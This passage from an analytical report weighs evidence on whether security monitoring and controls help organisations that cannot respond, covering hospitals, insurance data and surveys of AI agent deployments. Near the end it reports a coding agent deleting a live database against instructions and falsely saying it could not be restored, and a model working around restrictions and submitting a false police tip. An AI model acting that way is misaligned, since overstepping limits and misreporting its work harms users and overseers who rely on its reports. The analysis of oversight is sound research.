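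A response team can only act when somebody calls it, so this result does not necessarily count against the importance of response. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports 48.7 team calls per 1,000 surgical patients at one hospital, where mortality was lower after the team was introduced. MERIT recorded 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions. The single hospital spent 12 months preparing, compared with four in MERIT. Surgical patients are not the same as all admissions, and MERIT had too few hospitals to detect a modest effect. Still, response in MERIT may have failed because staff called the teams too rarely.

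How long a team has been in place may also matter. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, used hospital records from Melbourne and linked the teams to lower mortality after two years of service, whereas MERIT stopped after six months. The Melbourne study was retrospective, so other improvements over those years could explain part of the result.

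When hospitals that already have a response team fail to rescue patients, it is mostly because staff didn't monitor them, recognise the danger or call the team, according to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*. If so, these hospitals have the most to gain from better alarms. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied an automated alert system in California. Software estimated each patient's risk from the electronic record, and nurses working remotely screened the alerts and passed serious ones to the hospital's response team. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was about 16% lower than among similar patients at hospitals where the system wasn't yet running. The alerts and the remote nurses were introduced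 together, so the study doesn't show what the alerts would have achieved alone.

Some evidence from hospitals also suggests that weak organisations gain most. In *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009) examined whether the MERIT average masked a benefit in hospitals that started with more adverse events. Among hospitals with teams, each ten extra events per 1,000 admissions at the start was associated with a further fall of about six per 1,000. In the two with the highest starting rates, the rate fell from 15.4 to 5.9 and from 19.8 to 12.4, while the control hospital with the highest starting rate stayed at 14 to 15.

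But the starting rates came from only two months of data. A hospital that has had two unusually bad months will probably look better afterwards whatever it does, and the control hospitals did show a similar pattern for cardiac arrests. When Chen and colleagues divided the hospitals into those with high and low starting rates, they found no significant effect of the teams on the combined rate in either group. A high starting rate may also be due to sicker patients, in which case it is a poor measure of how well a hospital is run. The intervention was a response team, so even a real effect wouldn't show that alarms help where nobody answers them.

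### What an unread log is worth

People who recommend logging for everybody reasonably reply that a log can be useful even if nobody reads it at the time, because it may deter misbehaviour, help an investigator later, or give the organisation something to learn from.

Udaipur is a fairly direct test of deterrence. Attendance should have held up for as long as the machines were running if the record alone had deterred absence, but it didn't. Research on security cameras is more favourable. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, pooled 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. Schemes in which operators actively watched the screens had larger effects than passive ones. This is better evidence that monitoring helps less without a response than that it doesn't help at all. The comparison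 may also overstate what the operators contribute, because towns that pay people to watch cameras may also spend more on lighting and patrols.

An organisation that isn't ready to respond can also benefit when attackers fear detection by one that is. Microsoft believes that the hackers who held its signing key limited their targets, weighing the information they wanted against the risk of detection. If so, they spared some organisations that would never have noticed them. But Microsoft is guessing at the motives of people it couldn't question.

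The case that monitoring helps with later investigation is stronger. After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, any further use of it had to be malicious, and the company searched its own logs and identified victims who had noticed nothing. Investigators likewise used the HSE's neglected antivirus alerts to help reconstruct the attack. Someone still has to read the logs, but an outsider can do so months later, so an organisation with no security staff of its own may benefit.

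Detailed logs can be worth their cost even if nobody at the firm reads them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the logs cost $2,000 a year, the yearly chance of a serious incident is one in ten, and an outside investigator with the logs could prevent $50,000 of further losses, perhaps by finding which stolen passwords still work. The logs then save an average of $5,000 a year, or $3,000 after their cost. If the firm deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers half of its incidents later than that, the average saving falls to $2,500 and the net gain to $500.

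How long logs are kept matters a good deal here, and more so if an AI agent's mistakes are also discovered late. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier than Microsoft had announced, because the company normally kept logs for 30 days. Microsoft also lacked the logs to work out how the hackers had got the key. The Board recommended that cloud companies give customers logs of all access to their data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It accepted that many customers would still need other tools to analyse them.

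Investigation can't undo everything, of course. It can show which mailboxes an intruder has read, but the intruder has still read them.

Unready organisations seem to do worst at learning from the information they have. The HSE had plenty of information about its weaknesses before the attack. The Comptroller and Auditor General describes a 2018 internal audit that found servers running software that had been unsupported since 2015, and a 2019 internal audit that found no standard approach to backups. Managers accepted the recommendations, but PwC found limited progress on known problems over several years. The HSE brought in 24-hour monitoring only after the attack. Had it done so earlier, it would probably have learned little from the raw logs, since it was slow to act even on auditors' reports addressed to its managers.

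The State Department is the opposite case. Its alert rule came out of years of working with the logs, so monitoring can help create the readiness it depends on, provided that some staff read the logs. This complicates the advice to become mature first and add monitoring later, because an organisation's staff may need the logs to learn what normal activity looks like.

### Less benefit or no benefit

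There is fairly good evidence that unready organisations benefit less from monitoring meant to stop harm in progress. The evidence comes from very different settings, and in Udaipur the same centres benefited less when the response declined. None of these studies randomly assigned both the monitoring and the response, so it is unclear how much less unready organisations benefit.

The claim that monitoring has no benefit is easier to defend for a single incident than for an organisation. The HSE's alerts didn't prevent the encryption in May 2021, but an organisation that ignores most alerts may still act on a few. Those few may not be enough to justify the cost of monitoring.

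Stored logs have some benefit whenever a competent person is likely to examine them before they expire, even if nobody can respond to alerts when they arrive. An organisation that can't yet respond to alerts may therefore do better to start with cheap logs, keep them for a long time, and know which outside firm it would call.

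## Whether statistical studies find the pattern

The HSE and the State Department are only two organisations. Researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of organisations at a time to find out what controls do more generally. Many of these studies cover American hospitals, because surveys record which security software they run and public databases list their data breaches. None of the studies involves AI agents, and only some test whether a control's effect depends on the organisation.

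### Symbolic adoption in hospitals

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish symbolic from substantive adoption. In symbolic adoption, an organisation takes up a practice for the sake of appearances without building it into daily work. Their example is a burglar alarm sticker, which may put off burglars even if the house has no alarm. In substantive adoption, the practice becomes part of how the organisation runs. Angst and colleagues expected security technology to work better over time where adoption was substantive.

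They followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them to 938 publicly reported breaches. They measured security technology by counting how many of ten tools a hospital had, such as a firewall, encryption or intrusion detection. A statistical model then divided the hospitals into two groups. Within each group, the chance $p_t$ of a breach $t$ years after 2005 follows

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (a + bT) + (c + dT)\,t,$$

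where $T$ is the hospital's average number of tools. The coefficient $b$ shows whether hospitals with more tools started with more breaches, and $d$ shows whether their breaches rose faster.

| Group | Link between tools and starting level ($b$) | Link between tools and yearly trend ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | −0.12 (p = 0.52) | 0.06 (p = 0.05) |
| Substantive | 0.38 (p < 0.01) | 0.02 (p = 0.15) |

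More security technology was associated with a rising trend in breaches among symbolic adopters, but with no significant trend among substantive adopters. Angst and colleagues concluded that symbolic adoption makes security technology less effective.

But more technology was not associated with fewer breaches in either group, although Angst and colleagues had predicted that it would be among substantive adopters. At most, substantive adoption seemed to keep breaches from increasing.

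The two trends may not differ. The gap between them is 0.04, which is only a little larger than its standard error of about 0.03 (calculated from the two estimates' standard errors of 0.03 and 0.01, assuming the estimates are independent). One coefficient is just inside the usual threshold for significance and the other is just outside it, which is weak evidence that they differ.

The starting levels also complicate the comparison, because on the log-odds scale technology looks worse for substantive adopters than for symbolic ones in every year of the study. By 2013, when $t$ is 8, one more tool went with an increase in the log odds of a breach of $-0.12 + 8 \times 0.06 = 0.36$ for symbolic adopters and $0.38 + 8 \times 0.02 = 0.54$ for substantive ones. That is 43% higher odds for the symbolic group and 72% higher odds for the substantive group.

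The main weakness is how Angst and colleagues formed the groups. They had no measure of whether hospital staff used the tools properly. Instead, the model looked for two groups with different breach trends and estimated each hospital's chance of belonging to each. Only then did Angst and colleagues check which kinds of hospital were in which group. Hospitals in the group with the steep rise tended to be older, smaller, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller hospital chains. This was mostly what their theory predicted for symbolic adopters, so they gave the group that name. (The theory also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but they were more often in the other group.)

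The paper reports that breaches rose steeply among symbolic adopters, but this partly reflects how it picked them, because it used breaches to define the groups. Similarly, a teacher who sorted pupils by whether their marks were falling and labelled one group lazy would find that lazy pupils' marks fall. The estimated link between tools and the trend in breaches within each group isn't circular in quite this way, but it still depends on that grouping.

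The symbolic group was probably also small. In the model, hospitals in this group were about 38 percentage points more likely to have a breach in 2013 than those in the other group, yet only 121 of 5,882 hospitals had a breach that year. If the model is roughly right, the symbolic group can't have included much more than 5% of hospitals. It seems to have consisted of a few hundred hospitals with an unusually high number of breaches, rather than typical small hospitals.

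The count of 938 also overstates how much evidence there is. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded a breach at every hospital in the chain. They did this because most chains keep a shared index of patients, but it means that one stolen database could appear in the data many times.

### Studies that measure the organisation

Other researchers have avoided the circularity by measuring directly how organisations manage security. Some of their results favour the view that controls need a mature organisation. In *Healthcare Security Strategies for Regulatory Compliance and Data Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) tested for an interaction in 250 healthcare organisations and found that the capability to prevent incidents complements security resources. In an earlier paper, *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance*, Kwon and Johnson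 (2011) found that audit policies and security policies together had a more significant effect than either alone. But that interaction is between two sets of policies, and a more significant effect isn't necessarily a larger one.

Li, Leung and Yue (2023), in *Where is IT in Information Security?*, followed 311 US-listed firms for eight years. They found that security awareness changes the relationship between IT investment and data breaches, and that firms aware of countermeasures put their IT to better use. The study looked at IT investment in general, not at investment in a particular control. It measured awareness by counting security terms in the firms' regulatory filings, according to Gandal, Moore and colleagues in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. This measure is indirect, because a firm can write a great deal about security without having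 anyone on call.

Another paper by the same two hospital researchers, Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), suggests the opposite. It used data from 243 hospitals to compare those with mature and immature security operations. Complying with regulations significantly improved actual security in the immature hospitals but not in the mature ones. We would expect this if mature hospitals already did most of what the rules require, so that compliance and maturity are substitutes. However, the study relies on perceived compliance and, as with the hospital trends above, finding an effect in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

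Che-Wei Liu, Peng Huang and Henry Lucas studied 504 US universities over four years. According to their business school, Maryland Smith (2020), universities that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and those with a wide assortment of systems and vendors appeared to benefit more from this. The first finding is a separate effect of organisation. The second is an interaction between two features of the organisation, and suggests that central authority helps more where systems vary widely. Neither finding shows whether monitoring or access control is more effective under central authority.

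Hüseyin Tanriverdi, Juhee Kwon and Ghiyoung Im come closer to testing a control in their study of 445 American hospital groups from 2009 to 2017. They distinguish complicated groups, whose many connected parts share information in structured ways, from complex ones, where the sharing is unstructured. Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure* reports that the most complex groups, those with the greatest variety of referrals between hospitals, were 29% more likely than average to have a breach. Separately, the study looked at central data platforms, which standardise how a group's hospitals share data and configure security. In the most complicated groups, a platform would reduce breaches by up to 47%.

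The platform result does concern an interaction, and it suggests that a safeguard can help most in organisations whose structure puts them at greatest risk. But a complicated hospital group isn't necessarily unready. Building a platform that covers dozens of hospitals takes money, skilled staff and the authority to make the hospitals use it, so the groups that managed it may have been quite capable.

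This mixture of signs is roughly what the third position predicts, because the studies covered different controls and different parts of organisation. It is weak support, though, because nobody classified the links as chains or layers before seeing the results. The studies also rarely measure whether somebody acts on alerts in time, which is what matters most about them.

### What insurance claims show

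Insurance brokers have data on both controls and losses. In 2023, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident reports from November 2020 to November 2021. It compared how likely an incident was at firms with and without each control. The relative difference was largest for automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings to a firm's systems and restores them if they change. Firms without automated hardening were 5.58 times as likely to have an incident as firms with it.

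The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems that automated hardening works in any organisation, because the comparison depends on the 4% of firms that didn't have it. A firm that lacks such a common control probably lacks many others, and Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, so much of the ratio may be due to general neglect of security.

The 2023 report also can't show whether monitoring needs a response, because it doesn't compare firms that have monitoring and response with otherwise similar firms that have monitoring alone. Firms with basic monitoring and alert thresholds had a ratio of 2.19. The ratio was only 1.56 for a more demanding question, which added round-the-clock operation and the capability to contain incidents, but this doesn't show that response adds nothing.

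The report examines partial coverage for multifactor authentication. Firms that required it for remote logins had fewer incidents, with a ratio of 1.25. Firms that required it for administrator accounts or for the most sensitive data had slightly more, with ratios of 0.85 and 0.84. Firms that required it in all three places had a ratio of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents. This suggests that the parts of one control reinforce each other, perhaps because an intruder looks for whichever login is unprotected. Firms may also need to be well organised to find and cover every login, but the report has no separate measure of organisation to test that.

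Two years later, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reported that firms that regularly rehearse their breach response were 13% less likely to have a material incident. A rehearsal could help staff stop an intrusion before it becomes serious. Marsh's own explanation is that planning encourages good security habits and stronger controls, which would make rehearsal partly a sign of a ready firm. Either way, the 13% is an estimate for rehearsal alone and doesn't show whether alerts save more in firms that rehearse.

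In the 2025 release, each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection (software that looks for signs of an attack on individual machines) was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, going from no machines to all of them would reduce the likelihood by about 34%. Firms whose multifactor authentication resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker versions. The release gives no results for combinations of different controls.

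Marsh McLennan sells insurance services and risk advice, so it has an interest in firms adopting the controls that insurers ask for. Its data also leave out many of the weakest firms, which matter most to this question. It says that firms without the key controls risk being refused cover, so they are less likely to be among its clients.

### Undetected breaches

Ready organisations find more of their breaches. Kwon and Johnson found that healthcare organisations with better auditing had more recorded breaches, and thought the likely reason was that auditing helps organisations discover and disclose them. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten.

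Underreporting can make good organisations look bad, and it can also hide complementarity. In the invented example below, monitoring prevents eight incidents in the ready firm and one in the unready firm, but it also raises the share of incidents that each firm detects.

| | True incidents | Share detected | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unready, no monitoring | 20 | 30% | 6.0 |
| Unready, monitoring | 19 | 35% | 6.7 |
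| Ready, no monitoring | 20 | 50% | 10.0 |
| Ready, monitoring | 12 | 90% | 10.8 |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that monitoring slightly increases incidents in both firms, by about the same amount. The ready firm gets eight times as much benefit as the other firm, but none of that benefit appears in the records.

### Controls bought after an attack

Organisations often buy security products in response to a recent incident. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 US organisations hit by ransomware in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size and industry. The two groups had almost the same security products in 2018, but by 2022 the attacked organisations had gone from covering 1.9 of twelve product categories to 4.3, and the others from 2.0 to 3.6. The 2022 figures alone would show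 that organisations with more security products were more likely to have been attacked.

Firms also build up their readiness after an attack. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, found that breached firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs. The firms with both controls and staff therefore include many that attackers had already targeted. Athey and Stern worried about this kind of unobserved difference, and it could make a useful combination of controls and staff look worthless.

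The estimated effect of security precautions can depend heavily on whether a study accounts for when firms adopted them. Gandal and colleagues used an official survey of Israeli firms and studied the 993 that knew of a 2017 government directive on security. In their initial analysis, firms with more precautions were more likely to have had to handle an attack in the past year. They then used full implementation of the directive as an instrument, reasoning that firms that followed it had probably adopted their precautions before that year. With this method, more precautions lowered the chance of an incident. For large firms with online sales and cloud services, adopting all six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, reduced it from 80% to 42%.

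The positive coefficients in the hospital study might reverse in the same way. Angst and colleagues checked whether one year's technology predicted the next year's breaches, and got much the same results. But a time lag doesn't control for lasting differences between hospitals, such as some holding records that thieves particularly want.

Some of the 38-point reduction in the Israeli study could be due to readiness. Firms that fully implemented the directive had 15.8 precautions on average, compared with 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had handled an incident, compared with 49%. Gandal and colleagues adjusted for things like size and industry and attributed the whole remaining gap to the extra precautions. But they interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and a vigilant firm may also train its staff better and act on warnings faster. They did not test whether precautions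 worked better in some firms than in others, apart from showing results for firms at different levels of risk.

The effect of timing is hard to interpret even when researchers can observe it. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes a five-year study of 2,386 US hospitals that linked security investments made before a breach to lower failure rates than investments made in response to one. Planned investments may work better, but every hospital in the second group had already had a breach and may have been at greater risk for reasons that security investments would not fix.

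### When the scale changes the answer

The return on a control depends on the absolute loss it prevents, but most of these studies report odds, ratios or percentages. The hospital study shows that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison. In 2013, one more tool was associated with a 72% increase in the odds of a breach among substantive adopters and a 43% increase among symbolic ones. If the chance of a breach was 1% in the substantive group and 39% in the symbolic group, which matches the 38-point gap in the model, the extra tool would be associated with a rise of 0.7 percentage points in the substantive group and about 9 points in the symbolic group.

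So the same coefficients make technology look worse for substantive adopters on one scale and much worse for symbolic adopters on the absolute scale. Angst and colleagues' conclusion looks better on the absolute scale, but most of the difference there comes from the gap in breach rates between the groups, which the method built in.

Percentage reductions alone show which organisations gain the most from a safeguard only in special cases. If a safeguard achieves its largest percentage reduction in the organisations with the highest baseline risk, as the data platforms may do, its absolute benefit must also be largest there. If the percentage reduction is larger where baseline risk is lower, the reader needs the actual rates, which Marsh McLennan does not provide with its ratios or percentages.

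### A better test

A better study would randomly assign the control and readiness separately. For example, a company that supplies coding agents could recruit 400 firms, randomly choose which ones get alerts, and then make a second random choice of which ones get an on-call response team. About 100 firms would get each combination, including combinations that firms rarely choose themselves. Any differences between the groups in past attacks or in how careful their engineers are would then be due to chance.

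A study that counted real incidents would have too few to find the pattern. If 2% of firms have a serious incident each year, and the team increases the benefit of alerts by one percentage point, a one-year study would need about 25,000 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is several times the number of hospitals in the United States.

Researchers could instead stage incidents, with the firms' consent but without telling staff when. An agent could start deleting a decoy database, and the researchers would record whether anyone stopped it and how much it deleted first. Because the researchers would know about every incident, ready firms' better detection wouldn't skew the data. If about half of the incidents succeed, the study would need around 3,100 incidents, or eight per firm, to detect an interaction of ten percentage points, and somewhat more if results within a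 firm tend to be alike.

The researchers should also measure each firm's readiness before the study starts, and do so by observation, such as timing how long the firm takes to restore a backup. They should state in advance which controls they expect to form a chain with readiness and which a layer. Adding a write block would make this a sharper test, because readiness should change the benefit of the block and the benefit of alerts in opposite directions. They should report the work or money lost in each group so that readers can calculate absolute savings.

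Staged incidents would not show how often agents cause real damage, or whether monitoring deters employees from misusing the agents. Researchers would have to estimate separately how often real incidents happen before they could say whether alerts are worth their cost.

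## What AI deployments show so far

No trial like this seems to exist for AI agents yet. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly surveys in which managers describe their own organisations, plus IBM's yearly study of data breaches and public accounts of particular incidents.

### How common the controls are

In a survey reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said their organisation now lets AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago. This measures change over a year, not how many organisations let agents act without human sign-off in general. A firm could answer yes whether it had stopped approving calendar invitations or changes to its live databases. Only about three in ten would let an agent change live systems or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

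The following month, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. In the survey, 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 87% also said AI projects need faster authorisation. A manager tired of waiting for approval and one worried about uncontrolled agents could both ask for a "better way", so the first figure doesn't measure how many organisations lack controls. The survey also left out most weak organisations, because every respondent worked for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

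EY (2026) polled 202 senior AI decision-makers at listed US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and concluded in September that companies' processes and controls weren't keeping pace with AI. Almost all of the companies (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). And 47% of respondents knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). If a written policy counted as readiness, nearly all of these companies would be classed as ready despite these gaps.

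Respondents in other surveys also sounded better prepared when the question was broad. In a survey for the security company Cequence Security, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates asked 202 technology and security leaders about their AI agents. The table compares two of the results, reported by Mascellino (2026) in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, with the answers that Zorz reports.

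| Survey | Broad question | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| Zorz | 84% say they can see how AI reaches data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Mascellino | 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents have no more access than they need | 33% give agents least privilege |

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave agents excess privileges and only 22% applied their access-control frameworks consistently.

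Many of the organisations behind these surveys sell products or services to address the problems they report. EY advises companies on AI governance, Cequence sells security products, and Zorz's article quotes an executive of Illumio, which sells software for limiting what a system can reach. These commercial interests probably affect which questions the organisations ask and which answers they put in their headlines, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

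Even perfectly accurate surveys of this kind would measure only how common controls are, not how much harm an audit trail prevents or whether it prevents more in an organisation with staff to read it.

The gap between broad and narrow answers would also make complementarity harder to find. Suppose alerts save 50 in a firm that can trace what its agents did and 5 in a firm that can't, and a researcher counts firms as ready if they say they can see what their AI is doing. Of every 100 firms, 84 say this, but at least 35 of those can't audit every action. Alerts would then save at most about 31 on average in the "ready" group, and the researcher would miss much of the difference.

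### IBM's 97%

IBM (2025) reported that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked AI access controls. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security software, sponsored and analysed it. All 600 organisations in the sample had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. About 78 of them (13%) reported a breach that involved AI, so the 97% describes about 76 organisations.

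This figure alone can't show whether access controls prevent incidents. If, for example, 100 of 1,000 organisations had had an AI incident and 97 of those 100 lacked access controls, we would still need to know how many of the other 900 lacked them.

| Share without controls among the 900 with no incident | Incident rate with controls | Incident rate without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
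| 97% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 25% | 9.8% |

The 97% is the same in every row, but the comparison depends on how many of the 900 lacked controls. If half did, organisations without controls had incidents far more often than those with them. If 97% did too, both groups had incidents equally often. If 99% did, organisations with controls had incidents more often.

The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five had an AI-related breach (21%, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*), and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. As a rough comparison, 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data.

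These percentages imply that about 126 organisations had an AI incident and that only 10 of them had proper controls. About 241 organisations in the whole sample had controls, so about 231 of the 476 with no AI incident (49%) had them. The incident rate was therefore about 4% among organisations with controls and 32% among those without, which looks like strong evidence that access controls work.

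The comparison, however, treats two different questions as one. The 92% lacked *proper* access controls, which Emerging Europe says include role-based access and multifactor authentication, while the 40% used any access controls at all. An organisation with inadequate controls could therefore fall into both groups. If 40 of the 116 organisations that lacked proper controls were in this position, 50 of the 241 organisations with some control had an incident, as did 76 of the 361 with none. Both rates are then about 21%, and the difference disappears. Such cases are likely, because a manager whose system has just been breached will be inclined to say that its controls weren't proper.

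Another difficulty is that IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a data breach, so its sample excludes any whose controls had kept out every attacker. Organisations that barely use AI may also have neither AI access controls nor AI to attack, which would make the controls look less useful than they are.

We would also need to know whether access controls made more difference in organisations that were readier for them. IBM asked about one part of readiness, and only 19% of organisations said they coordinated their governance and security teams, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). In principle, IBM could compare AI incident rates with and without access controls, separately for organisations that coordinate these teams and those that don't. But only about 10 organisations had both proper controls and an AI incident, which is too few to split into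 two groups.

The causes of the breaches suggest that access control depends partly on one kind of readiness, which is keeping track of AI systems and what connects to them. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each, according to IBM (2026). A firm could restrict who uses its AI model and still leave a forgotten plug-in open. Organisations also seem to be losing track of more of their AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that incidents involving shadow AI, which staff use without their employer's approval, rose from 20% of IBM's sample to 43% in a year.

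IBM also estimates how much various safeguards reduce the cost of a breach. According to Emerging Europe, identity and access management was associated with breaches that cost $225,622 less, or about 4.5% of the $4.99 million average. This is an average for the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether the saving was concentrated in well-prepared or badly prepared organisations.

### A survey that asked about outcomes

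EY and Oxford Economics came closer to measuring whether controls work. In a survey published in December 2026, they asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders whether their organisations could monitor their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. Organisations that could do all of this for most or all of their agents had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control". Only 6% qualified, or about 105 respondents.

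Among surveyed organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full chain said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

The comparison can't separate controls from readiness because EY's definition combines them. Monitoring is a control, while the capacity to recover is part of readiness. The 62% covers organisations with only monitoring, those with only recovery, and those with neither. A difference of 15 percentage points could arise if monitoring and recovery were complements, but also if each helped by the same amount regardless of the other. The studies of whole systems of practices that Ennen and Richter reviewed had the same problem.

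An organisation whose agents take more wrong actions is also less likely to stop *every* one. If every organisation stops 95% of wrong actions, one with five wrong actions has a 77% chance of stopping them all ($0.95^5$), while one with nine has a 63% chance ($0.95^9$). Two groups with identical controls could therefore produce almost exactly EY's result if one group had fewer wrong actions.

Poor monitoring may bias the comparison in the other direction. An organisation that never notices half of its agents' mistakes can honestly say it stopped all the ones it knew about. If this happened often, the 62% is too high and the full chain helps more than the survey suggests. EY also didn't assess how severe the problems were. 99% of respondents reported at least one problem or near miss that needed someone to intervene.

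The survey has better evidence on whether well-prepared organisations give AI more authority, which determines how much harm there is to prevent. Among organisations with the full chain, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. These answers describe willingness rather than what agents actually do, but they support the assumption that the harm at stake grows with readiness. If so, monitoring may prevent more harm in the best-prepared organisations than their low rate of accidents would suggest.

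In EY (2026), 64% of respondents with the full chain named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of the others. In an earlier survey of 975 executives by EY (2025), those with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth. Neither result measures harm prevented. Companies that are already doing well can more easily afford monitoring, so their financial success may have preceded the controls.

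### Which step failed

Individual incidents sometimes show where controls fail, but they can't show how often. An organisation can prevent or limit harm by restricting what an agent may do, recording what it did, reviewing the record, and responding.

In the survey that Zorz describes, about a quarter of organisations had seen an AI agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one access data it shouldn't have accessed or start an action that nobody had approved. Only a quarter named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. More relied on guardrails, which are instructions and constraints built into the AI itself. Illumio's executive blamed firms' reluctance to interrupt a useful agent, and said the day when they tighten its access "rarely comes".

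In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application on Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing it to an agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function himself, and it worked.

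Narrower permissions that limited the agent to a test copy would have prevented this, regardless of the instruction. The working restore function recovered the data, but Lemkin still lost time and was alarmed. In the case Antipov described, the backups saved only part of the data. A write block would have saved the rest, so it would have been more useful there than in Lemkin's case. This fits the pattern for independent layers, although two cases are too few to test it.

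Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Replit can tell which database is live because it hosts both, so its customers get the protection without needing to know how to set it up.

Record-keeping failures are probably more common than published cases suggest, because an organisation with no record of what its agent did has little to publish. Just over 46% of respondents to the Cequence survey said they couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. Seven of the 202 organisations said they most often first heard from a customer or partner that an agent had acted outside its scope.

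A review can fail even in an organisation with great technical skill. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, while Anthropic was testing the model or using it internally. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

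In one of these cases, in July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Months later, Anthropic could still work out what had happened, so some record must have survived, and the slow step was finding the incident in it.

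Anthropic didn't lack expertise, since few organisations can know more about Claude. But someone also has to check the output of routine tests soon enough, and a company can be excellent at building models without having arranged this. The case also suggests that even an expert organisation can benefit from a control that works unattended. A block on submitting forms to outside websites would have stopped the false tip in July, whether or not anyone was reading the logs. Anthropic took a similar but broader step, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

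Elsewhere, reviews may be slow because nobody is clearly responsible for them. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, conducted for Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco. Of those surveyed, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for the AI. The HSE had a similar weakness before its ransomware attack.

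Response is often too slow for the fastest harms. Only 32% of organisations in the Cequence survey said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An agent can delete a database in seconds. For most of these organisations, an alert would come in time to limit a slow leak of customer records, but only a block or a backup could save the database. In the EY and Oxford Economics survey, 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, though this helps only once somebody knows the agent has gone wrong.

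### Who checks a model after deployment

Hospitals provide a larger set of data on whether organisations check the AI they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. In the survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients might deteriorate. Most of these hospitals got their models from their electronic health record supplier. A model that works well on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's, so hospitals need to test models on their own data. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

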